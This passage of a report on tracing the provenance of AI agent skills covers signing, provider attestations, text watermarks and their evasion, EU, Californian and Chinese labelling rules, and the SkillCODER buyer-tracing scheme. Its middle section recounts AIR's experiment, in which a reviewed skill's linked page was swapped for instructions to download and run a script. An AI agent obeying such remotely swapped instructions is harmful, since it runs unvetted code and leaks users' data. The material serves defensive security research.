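Harmless changes also break the check. Git can convert line endings when it copies files to a Windows computer, which alters every line. Removing the metadata block for agents that don't accept it also changes SKILL.md. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) dealt with similar differences in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, where they rebuilt published packages from source code and graded how closely the results matched the originals. The strictest grade required identical bytes. The next ignored packaging details such as timestamps, and a third also ignored differences in material that doesn't run, such as documentation.

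A signing scheme for skills could reasonably ignore line endings, but ignoring documentation would be a serious mistake because the agent follows the documentation. Changing "above 2 percent" to "above 20 percent" in Ana's third step would let many bad invoices through, even though no code changes.

### Replacing a signature, and adding to it

Ben can delete Ana's signature file, skill.oms.sig, and sign the folder himself without having to break her signature. Nothing in the folder then shows that Ana ever signed it.

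But Ben can't delete Ana's entry from Sigstore's log. If Ana kept her copy of skill.oms.sig, she can use it with the log entry to prove that she approved totals.py before Ben published it. This is good evidence against Ben's claim to have written the script, but only if Ana signed first. If she had published without signing, Ben's entry would be the earliest in the log and would make him look like the source.

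Some registries add their own signature. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, has supported author signatures since 2018 and has been able to countersign packages since 2019. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats the author's signature as evidence of who built a package and the registry's signature as evidence of which registry distributed it. A skill registry that countersigned every upload could give Ana a dated record even if she never used Sigstore.

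People could extend the same idea to edits. Each editor would sign a statement containing the digest of the version they received and the digest of the version they published:

| Signer | Version received | Version published |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | None | A |
| Ben | A | B |
| Chloe | B | C |

Anyone with all three versions could check every link and see what each person changed. The chain would be a signed equivalent of the HISTORY.md file Brown kept for the physics skill.

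The chain depends on each editor's honesty, though. If Ben leaves out version A, his statement looks like an original author's. He could also name a parent he never used, perhaps a well-known company's skill, to borrow its reputation. Requiring the earlier author to countersign would prevent false claims of descent, but Ana would then have to approve every adaptation of her work, and Ben could still leave out version A.

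### What a model provider would have to sign

None of these signatures can show that model M drafted Ana's skill, because neither Ana nor the registry observed M producing the text. M's provider did, and it could issue an attestation, a signed statement about the draft. PyPI's attestations offer a pattern, since they can tie a file to the repository, workflow and exact version of the code that produced it. For text from a model, the corresponding facts would be the model, the account and the request:

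```
file:     SKILL.md (draft)
digest:   sha256 71d0...
model:    model-m, version 4
account:  customer 58213
created:  2026-11-03 14:20 UTC
request:  sha256 c6e9...
signer:   M's provider
```

The account number could be a pseudonym that only the provider can link to a customer, so Ana could publish the statement without revealing her name. The digest of the request would let her prove later what she asked for, without publishing the conversation now. All this could go in the part of OMS's signed statement reserved for further claims.

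The attestation would cover M's draft, not the version Ana published, so she would need to keep the draft next to the final file. A reader could then confirm the provider's signature on the draft and compare the two versions to see what Ana had changed. This would be much stronger evidence than an Agent Trace record, which Ana's own software writes and she could edit.

The provider's attestation could still mislead if Ben had M spell-check Ana's finished skill, because the provider could truthfully attest that M had output the whole text under Ben's account. The request's digest would reveal this only if Ben handed over the conversation. A better attestation would also include the share of the output that repeated text from the request, which would be close to 100% in Ben's case.

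Whose key signs the statement also matters, because someone running an open-weight model on a laptop can sign a claim that any model wrote any text. The signature proves only that this person made the claim. Customers choose whether to publish an attestation, so a missing one wouldn't show that a human wrote the skill.

It is unclear whether any provider issues such attestations for text. *AEX* proposes something similar in its signed receipts. The cryptography is no harder than what PyPI already uses, so the difficult part would be deciding what to disclose about customers and persuading them to keep the attestations with their files.

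### The page that changed after review

A signature covers the files in a skill's folder, but a skill can send an agent elsewhere for instructions. "The Story of Skills", published in June 2026 by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR, describes an experiment that exploited this. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked their account against the traces the experiment left on GitHub.

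AIR wrote a competent skill for designing web pages and submitted it to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill directed agents to a design tool's documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first, the address led to the real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which the firm used to count the agents it had reached.

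AIR put that number at about 26,000. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and the firm was launching a managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method doesn't depend on the number, and The Hacker News notes that others have independently demonstrated the same blind spot.

Signing would not have prevented this, because the folder was the same before and after the switch and any signature on it would have remained valid. If the collection's maintainers had signed every skill they accepted, they would have signed this one too. The signature would have helped afterwards by proving that the file hadn't changed, which would have pointed investigators to the outside page. They would then have needed its host's records to find out who had changed the page.

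A publisher can bring linked material under the signature by copying it into the references folder. If the material has to stay online, the skill can include the page's digest and a script that stops if the page has changed. Either method requires a new version whenever the documentation changes, which is inconvenient for a tool that is still developing quickly. Many publishers evidently use neither method. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public AI add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that took instructions from unverified outside sources.

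### How many publishers sign

Skill signing is still at an early stage. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) listed a Sigstore-like system for skills as future work. NVIDIA describes its own signing as a public experiment and says that many registries can identify the uploader, but "far fewer" let developers verify the files after download. By November, according to *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), registries had started to make listing or signing depend on tests of whether a skill improves an agent's work. The share of public skills that are signed is hard to establish, but it must be small, since skills.sh alone has a million listings and the signed skills come from a few companies' catalogues.

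Software packages show how slowly signing can spread even when the tools are good. npm introduced Sigstore-based attestations in 2023 and PyPI did so in 2024. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the files uploaded that year included one. Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest version of each package in four registries, npm and PyPI among them, and found attestations on between 2.0% and 6.6%. Santos-Grueiro's figures are much higher because the study sampled packages with regular releases and counted any package that had ever had the evidence in question:

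| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 with an attestation | 17% |
| Packages in four registries with an attested latest version | 2.0–6.6% |
| Regularly updated npm packages with at least one attested release | 43% |
| Regularly updated PyPI packages with at least one attested release | 40% |
| Regularly updated Maven Central packages with a PGP signature | 99% |

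Maven Central, a registry for Java software, is so far ahead because it requires a signature on every file. PyPI doesn't, but it made attestations automatic for projects that publish through its standard GitHub workflow. That workflow relies on trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a registered workflow without a stored password or token. PyPI pioneered the method in April 2023, and npm added it in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Skill registries that want many signatures would probably do best to copy one of these approaches, since few authors will set up signing for a folder of text on their own.

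A signature also has no effect unless somebody checks it. PyPI verifies attestations when it receives them, but *PEP 740*, the standard behind them, makes no recommendation on whether installation tools should check them again. NuGet doesn't enforce its registry's countersignature at installation by default, and pnpm's rule is also off by default. NVIDIA's users have to install a separate program and run the verification command themselves.

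## Watermarks that a model adds as it writes

Signatures and attestations only work if they stay with a skill, and Ben can leave them out when he republishes Ana's folder. M's provider could avoid this problem with a generation watermark, a statistical pattern added to the wording as the model writes. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the provider's secret key can test for it, and copying the sentences also copies the pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such watermarks for their text in 2026 because a new EU law requires them.

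### Counting green words

The simplest design is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced in 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The watermark works on those scores:

1. A program combines the secret key with the previous token to produce a seed for a random-number generator.
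2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green part, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red part.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMARK*, write the adjusted probability of token v as

p(v) = exp(ℓᵥ + δ) / Λ if v is green, and exp(ℓᵥ) / Λ if v is red,

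where ℓᵥ is the model's original score and Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose M is starting the first step of Ana's skill, and "Find" and "Locate" are equally likely. If only "Locate" is green, a bonus of 2 makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "Find". The split changes with the previous token, so the mark doesn't favour the same words everywhere.

To test a text, the provider recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

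z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the excess of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. In a skill of 400 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. If 240 tokens are green, z = 4. If rewriting then removes half the excess, 220 green tokens remain and z = 2.

That loss is much bigger than it looks, because about one in 44 unmarked texts scores above 2, but only about one in 32,000 scores above 4. A provider that tested 2 million unmarked skills would wrongly flag about 60 of them with a threshold of 4, and about 45,000 with a threshold of 2.

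Both figures assume that tokens are independent, like separate coin tosses. This assumption holds less well for skills because they share so much text. If a standard paragraph happens to contain many green tokens, it raises the score of every skill that includes it. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that repeated content can increase false alarms for this reason. Exact copies of skills are so common on GitHub that one skill that scores high by chance could produce thousands of false alarms.

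### Marks that keep the model's own probabilities

The green list's bonus changes which words the model prefers, which can make the text worse. Providers that mark text in their products therefore use methods that change only the source of randomness, not the probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows about pi can later check whether the record of the game matches its digits.

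Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed the first such method in 2022. For each candidate token v, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives v a probability pᵥ, the program picks the token with the largest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ).

Suppose M has written "Find the purchase order with the same" and gives "number" a probability of 0.6 and "reference" 0.4. If R is 0.5 for "number" and 0.8 for "reference", the two values are about 0.31 and 0.57, so M writes "reference". Averaged over all possible keys, M still chooses each token with its original probability. But because the rule favours tokens with a high R, the provider can detect the watermark by recomputing R for every token in a text and adding up −ln(1 − R). This sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

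On its own, this method always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, solves this with a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens from its own probabilities, and numbers derived from the key determine which candidate wins each round.

Meta's TextSeal uses two keys and picks one of them at random for each token. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *TextSeal* that this adds at most 0.3% to the time spent choosing tokens. In 6,000 comparisons of marked and unmarked answers, across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality. The detector also looks for marked stretches inside a longer document, and it still detected them with high confidence when other text made up nine-tenths of the document. It could therefore help when M wrote two paragraphs of a long company manual, a case in which searching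 the provider's logs fails.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, October 2026) is a successor to TextSeal. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, it detected the watermark in 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal did.

### Why skills are hard to mark

All of these methods require the model to have more than one possible next token, because otherwise the key can't affect which token comes next. The formulas in *TextSeal* imply that a free choice between two equally likely tokens scores 1.5 on average, while a forced token scores 1, the same as unmarked text. A 400-token text made entirely of such choices would have an average total of 600, compared with 400 for unmarked text, whose total typically varies by about 20. If only one token in ten is a free choice, the average total falls to 420, which is hard to tell from chance.

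Much of a skill is forced tokens. The format fixes the header's labels, and once Ana's folder contains scripts/totals.py, any instruction to run it must spell the path exactly. Scripts are even harder to watermark. Anthropic says that code carries less of the mark than most other text, and that the mark applies mainly where the wording is arbitrary, as in comments.

A good detector can recover some of the loss by ignoring forced tokens or giving them less weight. TextSeal's detector uses a second, smaller model to estimate how much choice there was at each position, and gives the freest tokens up to ten times the weight of the most predictable ones. In the example above, a detector that could identify exactly which 40 tokens were free would compare a score of 60 with an expected 40. The excess of 20 would be about three times the typical chance variation of about 6, instead of about equal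 to the variation. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) instead presents marks designed for predictable text. It reports better detection than competing marks for the same loss of quality, but these marks still can't be added where the model has no choice of token.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short skills. With the green list and a threshold of 4, a 400-token text needs 60% of its tokens to be green, a 100-token text needs 70%, and a 25-token text needs more than 90%. A text of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach the threshold even if every token is green, so the provider could never tell from the mark alone who wrote a single step such as "Flag any difference above 2 percent."

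Predictable text can keep a watermark test from misleading an investigator. If Ben had M spell-check a skill that Ana had written by hand, only the corrections could carry the mark, so the test would probably find nothing. M's logs could still mislead the investigator. A translation, however, carries a full mark even though the ideas are someone else's, because the model chooses every word.

It is unclear how well any of these watermarks work on skill files. Tests have mostly used web articles, books and answers to general questions.

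### What survives editing

Ben changed one word of Ana's skill, so M's mark would be as strong in his copy as in hers. The mark would show that M was involved in both, but not that Ana's came first. N chose every word of Chloe's version, so M's mark would largely disappear from it. If N's provider marks its text, Chloe's version would contain N's mark instead.

Ordinary editing falls somewhere between these cases, and the published figures are discouraging. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

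Researchers have tried to make watermarks more likely to survive rewording by attaching them to the meaning of whole sentences. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats some regions of meaning as green. The model generates several versions of each sentence and keeps one that falls in a green region. Rewording a sentence changes its meaning only slightly, so the new version should usually stay in the same region.

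SemStamp, an early version, used each sentence to choose the green region for the next one. This made it fragile, because people and models often split or merge sentences when they rewrite. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22% at a 5% false-positive rate. Deleting a fifth of the sentences cut it to about 50%.

AliMark replaces the chain of sentences with one long secret string of bits. Each sentence must carry the next few bits, which the program reads from the sentence's position relative to a set of secret directions in the space of meanings. To test a text, the detector first makes variants of it, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences merged or one sentence split in half, so a text of 20 sentences has 40 versions, including the original. It aligns every version with the secret string, allowing for missing or extra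 sentences, and keeps the best match. Li and colleagues report that AliMark beat the other watermarks they tested under most kinds of paraphrasing, with the largest gains against the strongest paraphrasers.

SAMark's watermark doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. It uses two secret directions, and every sentence lies on the positive or negative side of each. For each answer, the program picks a random pattern, such as positive on the first direction and negative on the second. It then generates 64 candidates for every sentence and keeps those that fit the pattern. Among these it prefers sentences far from the dividing lines, because rewording is less likely to move them across. The detector isn't given the pattern, so for each direction it finds the side on which most sentences lie and measures how strongly they agree.

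Huo and colleagues compared SAMark with ten other methods on passages from books, before and after another model rewrote each document in different words. These are the detection rates for four of the methods at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Method | Unedited | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| SAMark | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| PMark, the next best after rewriting | 98.0% | 57.5% |
| Green list | 100.0% | 34.4% |
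| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 10.4% |

SAMark's lead is large, but it comes from one test. On a set of web pages, its detection rate after the same rewriting was 76.8%. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model generates about 47 tokens for every token it keeps. The weak result for SynthID-Text matters more in practice, since Google and Anthropic use versions of that watermark.

Sentence-level marks are especially unreliable in short skills. Even if all five steps in Ana's skill agreed in both directions, about one in 256 unmarked five-sentence texts would do the same by chance, or about 7,800 in 2 million skills. The number would probably be higher in practice, because steps about the same task have related meanings and tend to fall on the same side.

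### Marks that carry an account number

Every mark described so far can only be detected as present or absent, and it is the same for all of a model's customers. Researchers have also designed multi-bit marks, which carry a number that could stand for a model version or an account. A straightforward way to build one is to give each customer a separate key and test a skill with every key, but this multiplies the false matches. With a million customers and a threshold of 4, an unmarked skill would match about 30 customers' keys by chance. Phan and colleagues therefore recommend that providers report the false-positive rate for the full number of keys in use.

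*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, November 2026) describes a more efficient scheme. Each customer gets a 24-bit number, enough for about 16.8 million customers. A secret codebook maps the number to a 127-bit codeword, and each of the first 127 tokens carries one bit. As with the green list, the key and the previous token split the vocabulary in two, but one half stands for 0 and the other for 1. The program strongly favours the half that matches the next bit.

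To read the mark, the provider recovers the 127 bits and looks up the closest codeword. Any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the lookup still finds the right customer even if up to 17 bits have flipped. Random bits would come that close to any codeword less than once in ten billion texts, so a close match is strong evidence that the text carries the mark.

In tests, the scheme recovered numbers of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from texts of 200 tokens. It was less reliable on very short texts from some models trained to follow instructions, whose output is more predictable. Inserted words and heavy rewriting also remained a problem. Earlier methods were either inaccurate or slow. One recovered a 24-bit number from only 30.4% of texts, while another succeeded on 99.6% but took about eight hours to read a 32-bit number from a single text.

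This scheme would need some changes to work well for skills. The first 127 tokens of a SKILL.md are mostly the header, where the model has little freedom in what it writes, so the provider would have to start the code in the body. An account number in a watermark also has the same limits as one in a log.

No major provider appears to watermark its models' text with account numbers. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. This restraint is sensible, because whoever held the codebook could otherwise identify a customer who published anonymously.

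### Who can test for a mark

Only someone with the key can test for the watermark, and each provider has its own key. If Ana finds a suspicious skill and doesn't know which model wrote it, she would need each provider to check it. If Anthropic found no watermark, GPT or a person could still have written the skill.

Few people can ask for such a check. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview. It is open to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to some companies that must check their own output. Ana, an accountant with a copied skill, is unlikely to qualify. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes giving access to researchers first, and calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle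 to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson as saying he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public.

Providers keep detectors private mainly because attackers could use them to adjust a text until it passes or fails. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector would help them. Ordinary rewriting without a detector removed the mark from 70% to 95% of texts, depending on the watermark. A public detector that answered only yes or no raised those rates by 4 to 11 percentage points, and people who used it to forge a mark succeeded about 1% of the time at most. When the detector showed the score of every token, forgers succeeded with up to 79% of texts.

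These results make a good case for a public yes-or-no test, with a limit on how often each person can use it. Registries could then check new skills themselves. Providers would still have to keep their old keys for as long as anyone might want to test an old skill, because a new key can't detect a mark made with an old one.

### Imitated marks and false attribution

A mark that survives light editing also survives small malicious edits. Suppose somebody changes "above 2 percent" to "above 20 percent" in Ana's skill and adds a line that sends invoices to an outside address. Nearly all the original tokens remain, so the test still finds M's mark, and M's provider appears responsible for an instruction M never wrote. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing.

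*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts two watermarks in the same text. One depends only on the previous token, so an edit disturbs it briefly, while the other depends on everything written so far, so an edit disturbs it from that point on. If both marks are present, the text is intact, and if only the first is present, somebody has changed the text since the model wrote it. The detector ignores differences in spacing and invisible characters. The pair beat the best single mark at detecting tampering by more than 66 percentage points.

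This would be useful to M's provider, which could show that the malicious skill wasn't M's unedited output. It would be less useful to a registry looking for malicious skills, because honest users also edit their drafts. Ana's change from 5 percent to 2 percent, for example, would count as tampering.

Forgers can also try to put a provider's mark into text that its model did not write. One way is to learn from a large collection of marked outputs which words the key tends to make more likely. In tests by Milis and colleagues, this worked on most texts when each choice depended on the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three.

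The same researchers propose splitting the mark between two keys to counter forgers who exploit a public detector. Each token uses one of the keys at random, and the provider publishes a detector for only one of them. Genuine text scores about equally under both keys, but a forger who uses the public detector raises only the score under the public key, and the provider can see the imbalance. This exposed most of the forgeries, but up to 45% got through when forgers could see the public score of every token and kept the imbalance small.

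A detected watermark is therefore reasonable evidence that a model wrote much of a skill file, but weak evidence that it wrote any particular line. For a single line, the provider's stored output or a signed attestation of the draft would be far better evidence.

### Which providers mark their text

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and now lists every Claude model from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 as supported, along with the older Opus 3. For six older models, the mark may be missing under some settings. The watermark applies worldwide and covers Claude Code, which many people use to write skills. Anthropic also attaches a signed note to some files Claude creates, but its examples are image formats, so the note might cover a picture in a skill's assets folder but not SKILL.md itself. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* fairly describes the policy as narrower than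 the press coverage suggested.

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Milis and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, list TextSeal among the methods in production. On 6 October 2026, Rijo reported that developers using OpenAI's models through its API could opt in to watermarking immediately, and that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. The mark also covers code, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated in the EU* (Bonk, 2026). A skill drafted with ChatGPT in Canada may therefore have no mark, while one drafted there with a current Claude model would have one.

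### What the law requires

The EU's rules are the main reason for this activity. Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two weeks earlier. DLA Piper (2026) summarises the duty as making the origin of an output "marked, detectable, and verifiable". Here "origin" means only that the output came from an AI system, and Article 50 doesn't require the mark to name the model, the provider or the user.

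Companies that provide generative AI must mark the text it produces. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that people who use it have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and certain text on matters of public interest. Ana therefore wouldn't have to label an invoice skill. Systems on the market before 2 August have a transition period.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. It has about 190 signatories, and the European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Google pointed to SynthID when it signed (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Signing the code commits a company to follow it but doesn't show that the company's text already carries a mark.

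California and China have different rules:

| Law | In force | Covers text? | Must the mark name the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Yes | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No | Yes, with its version |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | No, but it must identify the provider |

California's law requires hidden marks that give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It would be the most useful law for tracing skills if it covered them, but it applies only to images, video and audio. Legislators postponed its original start date of 1 January 2026.

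China's measures require a visible label on many kinds of AI-generated text and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which contains the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The metadata is lost when a user copies text out of a chat window. Providers may omit the visible label if a user asks them to and accepts responsibility for labelling. They must then keep a record of who received the content for at least six months, and that record could help an investigator more than the label would.

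### Models that leave no mark

A provider can mark text only if it controls the software that generates the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Article 50 has no exemption for open-source systems, but users can still produce unmarked text this way.

Developers can instead train a model so that the text it generates carries a watermark. Phan and colleagues describe several attempts and note that further training, or merging the model with another, can weaken the watermark. The watermark may also be too faint to detect in a single text, in which case an investigator would need many outputs from the same model.

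Something similar can happen by accident. When Sander and colleagues trained a second model on text watermarked with TextSeal, that model picked up a detectable trace of the watermark. This could help Anthropic show that a competitor had trained a model on Claude's answers, but it would help little in tracing a single invoice skill. If Chloe rewrote Ben's version with an unmarked model on a laptop, there would be no watermark to show that a model had been involved.

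## Watermarks added to a finished skill to trace leaked copies

A generation watermark depends on the company that runs the model, but Ana can mark a finished skill herself, whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose she has expanded her invoice skill into a long commercial edition and sold it to fifty buyers. She can add an owner watermark, a mark in every copy that lets her recognise the skill later. If part of the mark differs for each buyer, that part is a recipient code, which she can use to identify whose copy leaked.

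Reading the code is easy if the leaked folder turns up on a public site. If Ben's copy has "clear" where Chloe's has "plain", for example, Ana only has to check which word is in the leaked copy. Reading the code is much harder if somebody loads the leaked copy into an online assistant and charges for access, because Ana can send the assistant requests and read its answers but can't see its files. *SkillCODER*, published at the computer-security conference CCS in November 2026, describes a watermark for this harder case.

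### Earlier watermarks for prompts

Researchers had already designed watermarks for system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a customer's first message. *PromptCARE* (Yao, Lou and colleagues, 2023) tunes a prompt together with a secret trigger. The model answers normally until a query contains the trigger, then favours a set of signal words. The paper's prompts include four-token strings that a program had tuned for one particular model, such as "tons storyline icia intrinsic" for judging film reviews.

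To test a suspect service, the owner sends it 512 queries containing the trigger and compares the answers with those from the owner's service. The method treats the suspect prompt as a copy if the two sets of answers show no statistically significant difference. This is weak proof, because the test can also miss a real difference.

*PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a more distinctive signal. It adds a few tokens to the prompt so that a secret query makes the model repeat a nonsense string such as "WORLDalipicker". It also changes some of the original tokens so that the prompt works poorly if someone deletes the added ones.

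Both methods are a poor fit for skills. They choose tokens by calculating how each change would affect the model's output, which requires the model's weights, so an owner can't use them with closed models such as GPT-5 mini. The chosen tokens also don't have to make sense. Yang and colleagues say their mark need not be readable because companies usually hide system prompts from users, but people who buy a skill need to read, check and adapt it. Yang and colleagues also did not test ordinary paraphrasing, arguing that rewording would ruin a prompt tuned token by token. But a skill in plain English can still work after being reworded, as Chloe's rewrite showed.

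Lengthening a skill can also make leaked copies harder to trace. *SkillCODER* adapted PromptCARE and PromptCOS to skills, gave each a recipient code, and then lengthened six test skills by 50% without adding new content. The share of copies traced to the right buyer fell from 82.1% to 67.5% for PromptCARE and from 80.4% to 64.5% for PromptCOS. However, PromptCARE still recognised the owner's skill about as well as before.

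### Hiding a dormant note

*SkillCODER* marks a skill with ordinary sentences instead of nonsense tokens:

1. A language model splits the skill into short passages and labels each one as a constraint, a workflow step, an example, a fallback, an output format or a note on context.
2. A program uses the owner's secret key to select passages of at least three different types.
3. It adds a conditional instruction to each selected passage. The one in the constraint says when the agent should produce a special block of text, the one in the workflow step says how to put the block together, and the one in the example shows what it looks like.
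4. A model compares the marked skill with the original and suggests changes that would make the additions less noticeable. This takes two or three rounds.

The researchers call the block a capsule. It has five fields: whether the capsule is active, which branch of the task the agent followed, the latest milestone, the agent's decision, and a slot for the recipient code. In the public version of the software, the capsule takes the form of a natural-sounding completion note, and the agent should write it only if a request contains three particular phrases. Part of Ben's copy might read:

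```
If a request asks for a currency summary, an approval list and
a payment calendar together, end with a completion note. Include
a clear overview and an orderly table.
```

A request that mentions only the payment calendar should get a normal answer. The instructions are spread over several passages, so the note may still appear if an editor deletes one passage.

Ben can read the added sentences in his copy, but the key and Ana's list of test requests are secret. For the method to work, nothing in the file can identify the sentences as a watermark, and they must be hard to remove without damaging the skill.

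### Thirty-two word choices

In Chloe's copy, the last sentence might say "a plain overview and a tidy table". Each pair of interchangeable words carries one bit, so "clear" could stand for 0 and "plain" for 1. The main tests used 32 pairs. When the note appears in a suspect assistant's answers, Ana's program checks which word of each pair it contains and takes a majority vote across the answers. If the program finds neither word, or both, it records an erasure, meaning a position with no readable bit.

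Fixed pairs are necessary because models reword text freely. In tests with the code written as free text, tracing found the right buyer only 17.9% of the time.

The buyers' codes come from a Hadamard code, here a set of 64 sequences of 32 bits in which any two sequences differ in at least 16 positions. That is enough for Ana's fifty buyers. The program looks for the buyer whose code has the fewest mismatches with the bits it has read. If e is the number of mismatches and s is the number of erasures, it accepts that buyer only if

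2e + s < 16.

Suppose the leaked copy is Ben's, with 3 words changed and 5 missing. Then 2e + s is 11, and the program names Ben. This is safe because every other buyer's code differs from Ben's in at least 16 positions. Even if the 5 missing words hide 5 of those differences and the 3 changed words match another buyer's code, that buyer still has at least 8 mismatches, compared with 3 for Ben.

With 6 changed words, which count twice, and 5 missing ones, the total is 17 and the program does not identify a buyer. Another buyer's code could have as few as 5 mismatches, compared with 6 for Ben's, so the nearest code might belong to an innocent person.

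Passing this check is only moderate evidence if somebody has scrambled the wording. If all 32 words were random, they would match one of the fifty buyers' codes closely enough to pass about 5% of the time. Lengthening the code to 64 word pairs would reduce that to about 0.06%, but Ana would have to fit twice as many coded words into the skill.

### Questioning a suspect service

Before Ana tries to trace the copy to a buyer, she needs to establish that the service uses her skill. She does this by sending pairs of requests. The first might ask the assistant to check an invoice and provide a currency summary, an approval list and a payment calendar. The second, a decoy, asks it to check the same invoice and provide a supplier profile, a tax breakdown and a discount list. If the service uses her skill, only the first request should produce the note, because only that request contains the true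 phrases.

A program gives each answer a validity v between 0 and 1, according to how closely any part of it matches the expected note. For n pairs, the overall score is

Score = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ⁺ − λvᵢ⁻),

where v⁺ is the validity for the true phrases, v⁻ is the validity for the decoy, and λ is a penalty of at least 1 for notes that appear when they shouldn't. The decoys deal with an obvious source of error. An unrelated assistant might end all its answers with something like a completion note, but it would do so for both requests in a pair, and its score would stay near zero. Ana concludes that the service uses her skill if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

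The researchers also prove a limit on false accusations. If an unrelated service has an expected score of zero or less, the chance that it passes the test is at most

exp[−2nτ² / (1 + λ)²].

With 32 pairs, a threshold of 0.5 and λ = 1, the exponent is −(2 × 32 × 0.25)/4 = −4, so the limit is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Raising the threshold to 0.6, the default in the public software, lowers the limit to about 0.3%. Using 64 pairs with the threshold still at 0.5 lowers it to about 0.03%.

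This is a worst-case limit, and the true rate should usually be much lower. In a small supplementary test, skills by other people that had never carried the mark scored zero. But the proof assumes that results for different pairs are independent, which might not hold if the assistant retains earlier requests. It also assumes that Ana fixed her phrases and threshold before she saw any answers. If she put a digest of her test plan in a public log when she released the skill, she could prove this later, just as a signature's log entry proves an early date.

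Marking one copy cost 16 cents on a rented processor, so Ana could mark all fifty for about $8. A full test of 64 requests cost at most 5 cents.

### What survived editing

The researchers chose two skills each from code review, data science and travel planning. In each field, one skill came from Anthropic's skill-creator and the other from a public GitHub repository. They made sixteen buyers' copies of each skill and ran them with six models: four small open-weight ones, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, which are programs that connect a model to tools.

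With unedited copies, owner verification was 99.2% accurate and the nearest code belonged to the right buyer 99.3% of the time. The owner figure comes from distinguishing true phrases from decoys on marked skills, so it doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag unrelated services if it were run on a large number of them.

The buyer figure is probably too high for other kinds of skill. On four more skills, from finance and IT operations, the researchers found the right buyer between 87.5% and 93.8% of the time. Increasing the number of buyers mattered less than changing the kind of skill. With 256 buyers and a longer code, accuracy was 97.4% in the one set-up they tried.

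They then edited the skills in various ways, in most cases requiring the result to keep at least 80% of its usefulness. They reported buyer tracing differently for different edits. Top-1 is the share of trials in which the right buyer's code was the nearest, and Top-3 is the share in which it was among the nearest three:

| Change | Owner verified | Buyer, Top-1 | Buyer, Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
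| Paraphrasing | 96.0% | – | 97.6% |
| Shortening by about 30% | 97.8% | – | 99.6% |
| Deleting secondary clauses | 98.1% | – | about 91% |
| Reordering sections | 97.0% | – | 99.8% |
| Removing or simplifying conditional clauses | 98.6% | 94.2% | – |
| Full rewrite by GPT-4o | 96.1% | 83.7% | – |
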